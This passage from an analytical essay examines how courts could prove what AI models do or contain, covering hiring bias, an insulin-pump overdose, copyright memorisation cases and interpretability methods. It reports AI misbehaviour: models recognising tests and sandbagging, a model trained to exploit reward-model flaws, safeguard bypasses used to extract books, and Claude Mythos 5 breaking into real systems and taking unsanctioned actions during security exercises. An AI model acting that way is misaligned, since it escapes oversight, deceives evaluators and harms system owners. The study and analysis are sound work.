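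The opinion binds only the EEOC and does not change the law that courts apply, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 21 July it also voted to propose ending the EEO-1, an annual report on the make-up of a company's workforce (Morrissette, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, 2026). Workday's EEO-1 reports are among the few useful records that Beeler ordered it to disclose. If employers stop compiling them, future claimants will have less evidence of results.

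### Rare failures and single decisions

Measuring results works badly when a failure is rare and resembles something common. Suppose a million insulin pump users have 20,000 severe lows in an ordinary year, and a hidden fault adds 37. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 140 (the square root of 20,000), so nobody would notice. Comparing every dose with the sensor reading would reveal the fault much sooner, because the number of doses given on low readings should be zero. But somebody has to suspect that kind of fault before deciding to count it, so some knowledge of how a system works is useful even for choosing which results to measure.

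Group statistics are also weak evidence about any one person. In the hiring example, the program would have recommended 90 more women at the men's rate. But it turned down 790, so each had only about an 11 percent chance of being one of the 90. None could prove from that figure that she had lost a recommendation because of the disparity. A court could still order the employer to stop using the program, or divide compensation among the women. Eric Loomis had the same difficulty with his risk score, since a tool that is accurate on average could still be wrong about him.

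Rerunning one woman's application without her career break would be better evidence, and it would still be a test of results. The law has to give her a way to get that test. Konrad and colleagues note that New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias but gives rejected applicants no meaningful way to challenge the decision.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are misleading if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them. Researchers exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, without reading the code.

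Language models may recognise tests too. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Other researchers prompted or trained models to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

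Road tests caught Volkswagen because its cars polluted on every ordinary journey. Monitoring would give no such warning about a model that misbehaved only on a rare occasion when it could do great harm. Konrad and colleagues want several independent evaluators to examine each use and publish their disagreements. They also accept that examining a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that this evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. This exception is substantial because it covers some of the systems people fear most.

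### Laws about reasons and copying

Under some laws, the reason for a decision is itself what must be proved. American credit law requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific reasons. A lender that cited her income when its program had relied on her postcode would break that rule, even if it would have refused her anyway. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that the duty covers black-box models. It has since withdrawn that guidance, but the duty remains in the statute. Changing her income and postcode one at a time would often show which mattered, so the lender might be able to give accurate reasons without tracing the program's calculations.

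This view is harder to apply in copyright law. A court can compare a chatbot's answer with a newspaper article, but if the dispute is about whether the weights contain a copy, the court has to decide what is in the model. A judge can't ignore an element of the claim because it is hard to prove, although legislators could change what the newspaper has to prove.

### An overdose without an explanation

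Nobody disputes that the pump delivered the four units. If the law treated insulin pumps like dynamite, the patient would only have to prove that the insulin caused her seizure. A doctor could probably establish that from the dose and the ambulance crew's measurement. The developer would pay whichever of the three explanations was true, even if the sensor had failed.

The developer could fairly object that it would be held responsible for another company's product. Supporters would reply that the developer chose which sensors its pump would accept. That choice is a reason to make the developer pay, but it does not show that the model made an error.

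Ordinary strict liability requires a defect, so it matters again whether the sensor caused the overdose. Comparing results might help her show that the software was the likelier cause. Suppose the pumps gave dangerous overdoses on two nights in every million before a software update and on 12 in every million afterwards, with the same sensors and similar users. About ten of every 12 overdoses since the update would then be due to it, which gives an 83 percent chance that hers was. If the update changed both the model and the connecting software, the comparison could not show which was at fault, but the developer is responsible for both.

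She could win on that evidence without proving that the model "had learned to disregard" low readings. If the pump had had the fault since its launch, there would be no earlier rate to compare, so she would need figures from other pumps that use the same sensor. In both cases, companies hold the figures, so she would still need a court to order disclosure.

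## What courts have found about the contents of trained models

Copyright suits are the best test so far of whether courts can settle what a model's weights contain, because a developer may be liable if its model contains a copy of someone's work. Two courts ruled on this question a week apart in November 2025. A Munich court found song lyrics in OpenAI's models, and a London court found none of Getty Images' photographs in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The courts had very different evidence, so the rulings conflict less than they appear to.

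### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a society that licenses music for German songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and "Atemlos". It alleged that the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, and that showing them to ChatGPT users also infringed copyright.

To gather evidence, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the first two verses, without web search. The answers were clearly recognisable as the lyrics, though they all changed the text somewhere. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on the lyrics.

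GEMA had to prove the rest to the strict German standard. It asked the court to apply *Anscheinsbeweis*, or prima facie proof, under which a judge may infer the usual cause of a typical event. GEMA argued that a system that trains on a lyric and later outputs it has typically stored it. It added that the whole process happened inside OpenAI's systems, where GEMA could not examine it. OpenAI replied that experience did not support such a rule. It said that its models learn relationships between words from the whole training set, and that no identifiable piece of data in them embodies a lyric.

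OpenAI also accused GEMA's lawyers of provoking the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by telling customised versions of the chatbot that they were experts on lyrics. To show how easily a user can steer the chatbot, OpenAI gave it thirteen small puzzles, such as six times six, and told it to combine the answers. This produced a jumble of lines from two of the songs. The court thought the example helped GEMA, because the puzzles led the chatbot to the words one at a time, whereas GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title.

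The court was convinced by the outputs themselves and did not need prima facie proof. It held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It left open how the models memorise text, because in its view the only question under copyright law is whether a work is fixed in a form from which people can perceive it again. An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards part of the original recording. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were stored.

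OpenAI relied on an exception that lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns, unless the owner has opted out. It accepted that it had to prove there was no valid opt-out. For the copies in the models, the court did not need to decide whether there was one, because it held that the exception does not cover copies that remain after training. The court added that the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the companies that run the models, so the owners of the works should not have to bear it. An appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de.

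### Getty's photographs in London

Getty originally accused Stability AI, the British company behind Stable Diffusion, of copying millions of photographs to train the model. Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom. The Munich court, however, has since forbidden the music generator Suno from copying certain songs for training in the United States (LG München I, 2026). Getty also dropped its claim about infringing outputs, after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them.

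Getty's remaining copyright claim was about imports. English law forbids importing an "infringing copy", and people in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion's weights, perhaps millions of times. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying its photographs. It expressly did not claim that the weights stored any of the photographs.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court had no real dispute to decide about what the model's weights contained. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted an expert's unchallenged calculation that the training images took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights for an early version took up 3.44 gigabytes. The weights file was therefore about 64,000 times smaller, with less than one byte for each of some five billion images.

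This calculation shows that the weights cannot hold all the photographs, but they could still hold some. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training images, probably those that appeared many times in the data. Nobody offered evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's photographs.

The judge held that a thing can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point, even for a moment. On the evidence she had, Stable Diffusion had never contained one. Some of the images it generated carried imitation Getty watermarks, and from these she inferred that its training data must have included watermarked photographs. Getty won part of its trade mark claim because of those images.

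The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the import claim but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear Getty's appeal.

### Facts about weights and the meaning of "copy"

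The two courts hardly disagreed about the technology. Both accepted that a network can learn general patterns from most of its training data and still memorise some items. The Munich court could compare lyrics the model had output with the originals, while the London court had no matching photographs. If Getty had shown Stable Diffusion reproducing one of its pictures almost exactly, the English judge would have faced a much harder case.

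She would then have had to decide whether weights that can regenerate a picture store a copy of it. The Munich court had to decide the same question about lyrics, and held that the weights did store copies. English law defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and the English judge held that an infringing copy need not be a physical object. Her ruling therefore does not rule out an English claim based on evidence like GEMA's, although she did not say that such a claim would succeed.

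More technical evidence would not settle whether a model's weights are a copy of a lyric. Two experts could agree on the exact probability that GPT-4o will produce each word of "Atemlos" and still disagree about whether the weights are a copy or a machine that writes the lyric afresh on request. The burden of proof does not help either, because it applies to facts that remain in doubt, not to what the law means, which a judge must decide.

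An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. If the court agrees, many claimants may need to prove only what a chatbot said. What the weights contain would still matter for the remedy. A developer can filter outputs, but OpenAI told the Munich court that nobody yet knows how to make a model unlearn a particular text. It also said that an order against copies inside its models would force it to stop operating in Germany.

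### Showing memorised text from outside

To test for memorisation, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage and check whether it continues correctly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens gives the chance that it will produce the whole passage:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a model was not trained on a passage but predicts it well, giving each correct token a probability of 30 percent. Its chance of getting 50 tokens right in a row is 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7 in 10²⁷. To have an even chance, it would need an average probability of about 98.6 percent per token. Long matches are therefore strong evidence that a model was trained on the passage, even when a chatbot's random choice of words introduces a few mistakes.

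The passage also has to be rare. A model can reproduce the alphabet or a standard contract clause without having learned it from any particular document, and it may have learned a famous line only from people quoting it. It helps to run the same test on a model trained before the work existed. If the older model continues the passage just as well, the words were predictable or came from an earlier source. Outsiders often can't make this comparison with a commercial chatbot, because developers retire old models. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany while GEMA's suit was under way.

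Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow exact measurements of memorization. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of completing passages that made up 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. The figure was 4.4 percent for an earlier Llama model of similar size. The newer model's figure for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, was only 0.13 percent.

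In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors, the evidence was that even prompts designed to draw out memorised text could not make a Llama model produce more than 50 tokens from any of their books. A claimant needs results for her own work, because someone who had tested only Harry Potter would have badly overestimated how much of those books the models contained.

Researchers can test commercial chatbots only through their outputs. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and repeatedly asked them to continue. They obtained 95.8 percent of the book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models, and GPT-4.1 eventually refused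 to continue, so its low figure may reflect its refusals more than its weights. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a text is absent from a model, although a successful one can prove that it is present.

All this works because the output can be compared with an original, which the pump patient doesn't have. If her pump's model had "learned to disregard" low readings, no document would show what that looks like, and four units of insulin could have many causes.

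### The newspapers' search through OpenAI's data

OpenAI conceded in the Munich case that it had trained on nine lyrics, but The New York Times and other newspapers have had to establish that it trained on millions of their articles. The Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its journalism. OpenAI answered that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had included parts of the articles in its prompts.

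OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024, its engineers erased the experts' search data from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use them to trace where OpenAI had used their articles. The newspapers' lawyers, who had spent more than 150 hours searching, said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested and denied that any files were lost.

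American procedure also lets a party ask its opponent to admit facts, and in this case the requests numbered nearly 500 million. Answering one per second would take almost 16 years, but a single computer search of the training data could answer many of them at once.

The obvious ways to search are by web address and by six-word sequence. Searching by address is quick but misses copies of an article on other websites. Searching by six-word sequence finds those copies but also produces false matches, because some common phrases, such as "at the end of the day", are six words long. An unbroken run of several hundred matching sequences would leave little doubt that the match is real.

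The newspapers also wanted users' chats, to see how often ChatGPT reproduces articles in ordinary use. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and that duty ended in September. In November she ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI said more than 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search them itself and disclose only the relevant ones. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the November order in January 2026.

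The judges' approach makes sense if the newspapers want to measure how often chats reproduce their articles, because a collection of only relevant chats can't show that. If one chat in a million reproduced an article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 such chats. But the logs are better evidence of what users saw than of what the weights contain, since OpenAI's filters may have blocked some articles.

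Cen and colleagues list ten recurring arguments over access to evidence. Five concern the request itself, and the other five concern the position of the company that holds the evidence. This case has examples of all five arguments in the second group: trade secrecy, users' privacy, technical difficulty, the form and cost of access, and what the company must keep. Most of the effort has gone into establishing what OpenAI trained on and what ChatGPT said, which are matters of record that can be established without understanding the network.

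### Ten weeks to copy a self-driving car

Under trade secret law, a company can prove that a rival used its secrets without finding a copy of them. The self-driving car company WeRide accused two former employees of taking its source code to a rival, AllRide. At that stage WeRide could not compare the two companies' code. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, WeRide's expert relied on the fact that AllRide had publicly demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of the employees left, and said that nobody could have developed the technology independently so quickly.

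AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, although most competitors put theirs on the bumper or the rear-view mirror. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. In *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2019), a federal judge in California found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that requires the claimant to show it will probably win. The following year he ruled against AllRide without a trial because the company had destroyed emails and other evidence.

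The radar is arguably the better clue, because a talented team with good open-source software might work faster than an expert would expect. Speed is an even weaker clue against a large AI company. Sarah Tishler, who wrote the firm's account, points out that such companies release new capabilities all the time, so a sudden improvement is not suspicious in itself. She wrote this after a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret claims against OpenAI. xAI said that former employees had taken its code, but it had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to take it or ever received it.

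### Who should prove what is in the weights

GEMA's victory is good evidence for leaving the burden of persuasion on the challenger when simple questions get the model to output the disputed text. GEMA met a stricter standard than "more likely than not" without examining the model's weights. The case is also the best example so far of a court ruling on a model's contents without addressing the mechanism.

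But GEMA began with a concession about the training data, and the newspapers did not have one for every article. A developer can search that data far more easily than an outsider can. Once a challenger shows that a model has output a long, rare passage, it seems reasonable to make the developer produce evidence of another explanation, such as a web search or a prompt that already contained the text. GEMA's prima facie proof would have worked in much this way. Under German law, the other side can defeat such proof by showing a serious possibility that something unusual happened, without proving that it did. In this respect it is similar to a Thayer presumption. *WeRide* supports a comparable rule for trade secrets, since a company that developed its product independently should have engineering records to show it.

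None of these cases supports requiring a developer to prove that a work is absent from its model's weights whenever someone alleges that it is there. Failed prompts could not prove a work's absence, however many were tried, and Getty, which had experts and access to Stability's internal messages, did not allege that the weights contained its photographs.

Moving the burden of persuasion may also help challengers less than they hope. In *Kadrey*, Meta had to prove that its training was fair use, a defence in American copyright law. The authors who sued still lost on fair use in June 2025, because Meta offered evidence that its models had not harmed sales of their books and the authors offered almost none in reply. Judge Vince Chhabria said that other authors with better evidence might often win.

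## How far evidence from inside a neural network can be trusted

Unlike GEMA, the pump patient has no original to compare with the model's output. So if she claims that the model "had learned to disregard" low readings, her expert may have to look for evidence in the model's weights and internal states. The developer would face much the same task if a court required it to prove the opposite. Who should carry the burden of persuasion therefore depends partly on whether anyone could meet it.

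### What the methods measure

Input attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Suppose an insulin pump's model orders four units only when glucose is high and has been rising. One attribution method removes each input in turn. Removing either one reduces the dose to zero, so each gets credit for four units. Another method starts with both inputs blank and adds each one separately. Neither produces a dose alone, so each gets zero. A third method, based on Shapley values from game theory, averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be added, and gives each two units. All three calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things.

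A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal state, the list of numbers h that the network computes on the way to an output. A typical probe calculates w·h + b and classifies the state as a yes when the result is positive. The patient's expert could train one to tell nights with low readings from other nights. She would have to test it on new nights, because with 1,000 numbers in each state and only 200 training nights, a probe can almost always separate the training nights perfectly, even if they were labelled at random. If the probe also works on the new nights, the information was present in the state, but the network may not have used it.

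To test whether the network used the information a probe found, researchers change part of the internal state and let the rest of the calculation run. If swapping in part of the state from a night with a reading of 190 changes the dose from zero to four units, that part affects the dose. Because this is an experiment, it is better evidence of causation than a probe, but the edited state may never arise in use and may activate connections that normally do nothing.

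A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train to describe another network's internal states. It rewrites each state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. For example, it might describe a state of 512 numbers with 32 features out of 32,768. Researchers, or another AI model, then look at what makes each feature active and label it with their interpretation, such as "low glucose".

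A language model can also give an account of its own behavior. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and anyone can ask a model afterwards why it did something. The pump's model outputs only doses, so such accounts would not help the patient, but they matter in disputes about chatbots and AI agents.

### Two procedures in one small network

Even in a network small enough to write out in full, two different procedures can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a pump has two glucose sensors, x and y. Each sends 1 if glucose is low and 0 if it is not, and the network should sound an alarm when they disagree. It has four neurons, units that each do one small calculation and output zero if the result is negative:

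a = x − y  b = y − x  c = x + y  d = x + y − 1

The alarm sounds if ½(a + b) + ½(c − 2d) is more than 0.25.

| x | y | a + b | c − 2d | Final number | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The patient's expert deletes c and d, finds that the alarm still works every time, and concludes that the network compares the sensors. The developer's expert deletes a and b, also finds that the alarm works every time, and concludes that the network counts low readings and cancels the alarm if there are two. Both experts have reported their experiments accurately, but each has described only half of the network.

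The difference matters if a sensor can also send 0.5 for "unsure". If both sensors send 0.5, a and b are zero, so the patient's expert would predict no alarm. But c is 1 and d is 0, so the final number is 0.5 and the alarm sounds. A court could expose the incomplete explanation by having both experts predict the network's response to new inputs, then running the network on them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two layers of three neurons on the same task. They tried every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network run on its own, and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in 535.8 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. They also started with two candidate procedures and searched the network for places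 that behaved like each one. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons in each layer rose from two to five. Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle which one was correct. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four tasks.

These are toy networks, and the result may not carry over to large models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. For a court, a better answer is that many of the rival explanations may agree on the disputed fact. If every explanation that fits includes the latest glucose reading as a cause of the dose, the judge can find that it was a cause without choosing between them. The result is a much bigger problem for a claim that depends on one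 particular explanation. An expert who shows that her explanation fits perfectly has not shown that it is more likely than not to be correct, because a rival explanation may fit just as well.

### Tools tested on untrained networks

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the maps again. Any map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed completely. Some did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, still traced the outlines of objects much as before. These maps had looked convincing partly because people see the same outlines.

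*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, using trained and randomised versions of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another AI model wrote a description and then used it to judge where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each word's numerical code changed at random every time the word appeared.

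The features did differ. In randomised networks they mostly responded to a single word or piece of a word, whereas in the later layers of trained networks they responded to a wider range of words. So the autoencoders found real structure in both, but one could not conclude from a high score that training had produced it.

In the pump case, a feature labelled "low glucose" might appear even in an untrained model, because its inputs are glucose readings. The patient's expert should therefore run two tests, which anyone with the weights can do. The first is to repeat the analysis on a randomised copy of the model, and the second is to switch the feature off in the real model and see whether the dose changes.

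### When an interested party supplies the explanation

These tests assume that the researcher wants the right answer, but a company that supplies an explanation may have an interest in the result. In 2022 Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that methods for explaining a decision after it is made, including input attribution, leave such a company too many choices. It can pick the method, its settings and the data it compares the decision with, and nobody has a true explanation to check the result against. In the pump example, a developer could truthfully report that rising glucose contributed four units, two or none. Bordt and colleagues concluded that such explanations can't serve their legal purpose when the two sides have opposing interests.

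That is a strong reason not to let a developer meet its burden of proof with a chart it made itself. The objection is much weaker if the patient's expert can run the same software with other settings, because a conclusion that holds under every reasonable setting is unlikely to be a product of the settings. The court could also require both sides to name their methods before either sees a result, as medical researchers often do before a clinical trial.

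### A search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders could discover what a model was trained to pursue. The researchers taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had only been taught about, which suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to exploit flaws rather than a list of separate habits.

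Four teams searched the model for problems without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

The result supports giving challengers access to the inside of a system, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with restricted access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment does not show which of the two a court would need to order. Every team also examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective. The experiment therefore could not measure how often such a search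 would wrongly report one, which a judge would want to know as much as the success rate.

### Readable neurons

For years most researchers thought they could not explain a network neuron by neuron, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron, in a network trained on images, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers tried to get round this problem with sparse autoencoders.

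In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

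A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came closer to giving an error rate. Given a written description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 100 of 10,000 passages and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16 percent of its positive predictions will be right. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage, so the descriptions captured much, but not all, of what the neurons do.

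What makes a neuron fire can also be a poor guide to its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron that adds the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the man who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when it fires does not mention John. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

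An explanation of a neural network can be hard to understand even when each part of it is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an anonymous reply, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. A jury would find it hard to follow an explanation that lists tens of thousands of neurons, even if each one had a clear label.

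Narrower questions need fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a network's workings about as compactly as the features from autoencoders. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. An expert might be able to present a circuit of that size in court, though other circuits might also explain the behaviour.

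In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in a retrained model by comparing each neuron with the same neuron before retraining. A challenger would need both versions of the weights to make this comparison. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. A developer that claims to have deleted something from a model therefore needs better evidence than the model's failure to produce it.

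None of this research was on networks that dose insulin, so the patient's expert would first have to show that the methods work on one. The expert would also struggle to show that specialists generally accept complete explanations of large models. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced, in Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding networks towards uses in present-day safety work. Both teams still think that partial answers are useful.

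### A model's account of itself

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. It said the models appeared to have believed the systems were part of a simulation, because this claim appeared regularly in their written reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and accepted that it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

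The investigators tested the explanation on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. They showed the computer outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier events. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three places, about 1 percent of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence in isolation, but something in the long exercise had changed how it interpreted that evidence.

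They also replayed the exercise from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The model's reasoning acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent, yet the model still acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, much as before. When they added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model no longer used its original route. The replays are better evidence of what drove the model's actions than its reasoning, because they don't depend on the model's honesty. They are still imperfect, since the investigators had to simulate some of the computer responses.

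The answers to follow-up questions were unstable: the share acknowledging possible real harm rose from 13 to 27 percent when the question promised that the answer would be a private note. Anthropic nevertheless puts the most trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It warns that one of its tools for translating internal states into English can invent explanations. But experience with a method doesn't guarantee a low error rate, and written reasoning produced the mistake in July. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so written reasoning may become weaker evidence.

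Two investigators with good access can still disagree about the cause of a model's behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of another security test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

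In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) proposes two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet to count as evidence of what it reports. The statement must really refer to the system that produced it, and the state it describes must be among the causes of the statement. A person's report of a headache normally meets both conditions, but a sentence that a model repeats because its training examples contained it meets neither, even if the sentence is true.

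A small language model called OLMo 2 denied being conscious 23 of the 25 times it was asked. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times out of 25. Šekrst traced the denials to the dialogues that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared well over 2,000 times per billion tokens in those dialogues, compared with 0.28 times in a close substitute for the model's original training text. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

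The models in the study had at most 1.4 billion weights, and consciousness is an unusually hard subject because nobody can check the answer. A chatbot's stated reason for refusing a loan is easier to check, because an expert can change the input cited in that reason and rerun the decision. But the court can then rely on the expert's test and hardly needs the chatbot's statement.

### Error rates, repetition and acceptance

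A judge applying the *Daubert* factors would ask how often each method is wrong, whether the other side can repeat the work, and whether specialists accept the method.

| Method | Known error rate | Can an opponent repeat it? | General acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | None for most real systems, because nobody knows the true shares | Yes, with the model, the input and the same settings | Widely used, but specialists disagree about which version to use |
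| Probe | Measurable on new examples, but only for whether information is present | Yes, with the internal states and labels | Good for that limited purpose |
| Intervention | Measurable for the effect of a stated change, over many runs | Yes, with the weights and the starting state | Good for effects, poor for a complete explanation |
| Sparse autoencoder | Scores exist, but can be as high for a random network | Yes, with the weights and the autoencoder | Disputed |
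| Neuron descriptions | Early figures for a few language models | Yes, for open models | Too new to say |
| Model's own account | None that applies generally | Partly, if the same version survives, but wording changes the answers | Poor as proof of internal states |

Repeating an analysis of a model's internals nearly always requires the developer's cooperation. A developer that relies on such an analysis as evidence should therefore have to either give the challenger enough access to repeat it or give up the evidence.

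### What each side could prove now

Of the five kinds of claim about the pump, claims about outputs are the easiest to prove more likely than not. Enough runs can show how the model responds to readings below 70 on realistic nights, although no number of runs can prove that it never orders insulin at such a reading. Either side can also prove that the installed program matched its description if a copy and an installation record survive, because experts can compare two sets of weights number by number without understanding either. But if the description makes a claim about the network's reasoning, comparing files is not enough to prove that claim.

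Claims about which input changed an output can also be proved if the developer kept the inputs, the internal state and the right version of the model. Neither side can test this for 2.05 that morning, because the readings are missing and the internal state seems to be missing too. The patient could still prove how the model treats sudden lows on other nights, which would make her account of that night more likely, though not necessarily more than 50 percent likely.

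The more a claim about a network's internal procedure asserts, the harder it is to prove. Courts can already find from a model's outputs that it has memorised text. With the weights, an expert could probably also show that a certain signal carries information about low glucose and that switching it off changes the dose. Except perhaps where the network is tiny or was built to be readable, neither side can yet show that one complete account of its procedure is more likely than the alternatives, so whichever side bears the burden of persuasion on such an account will usually lose.

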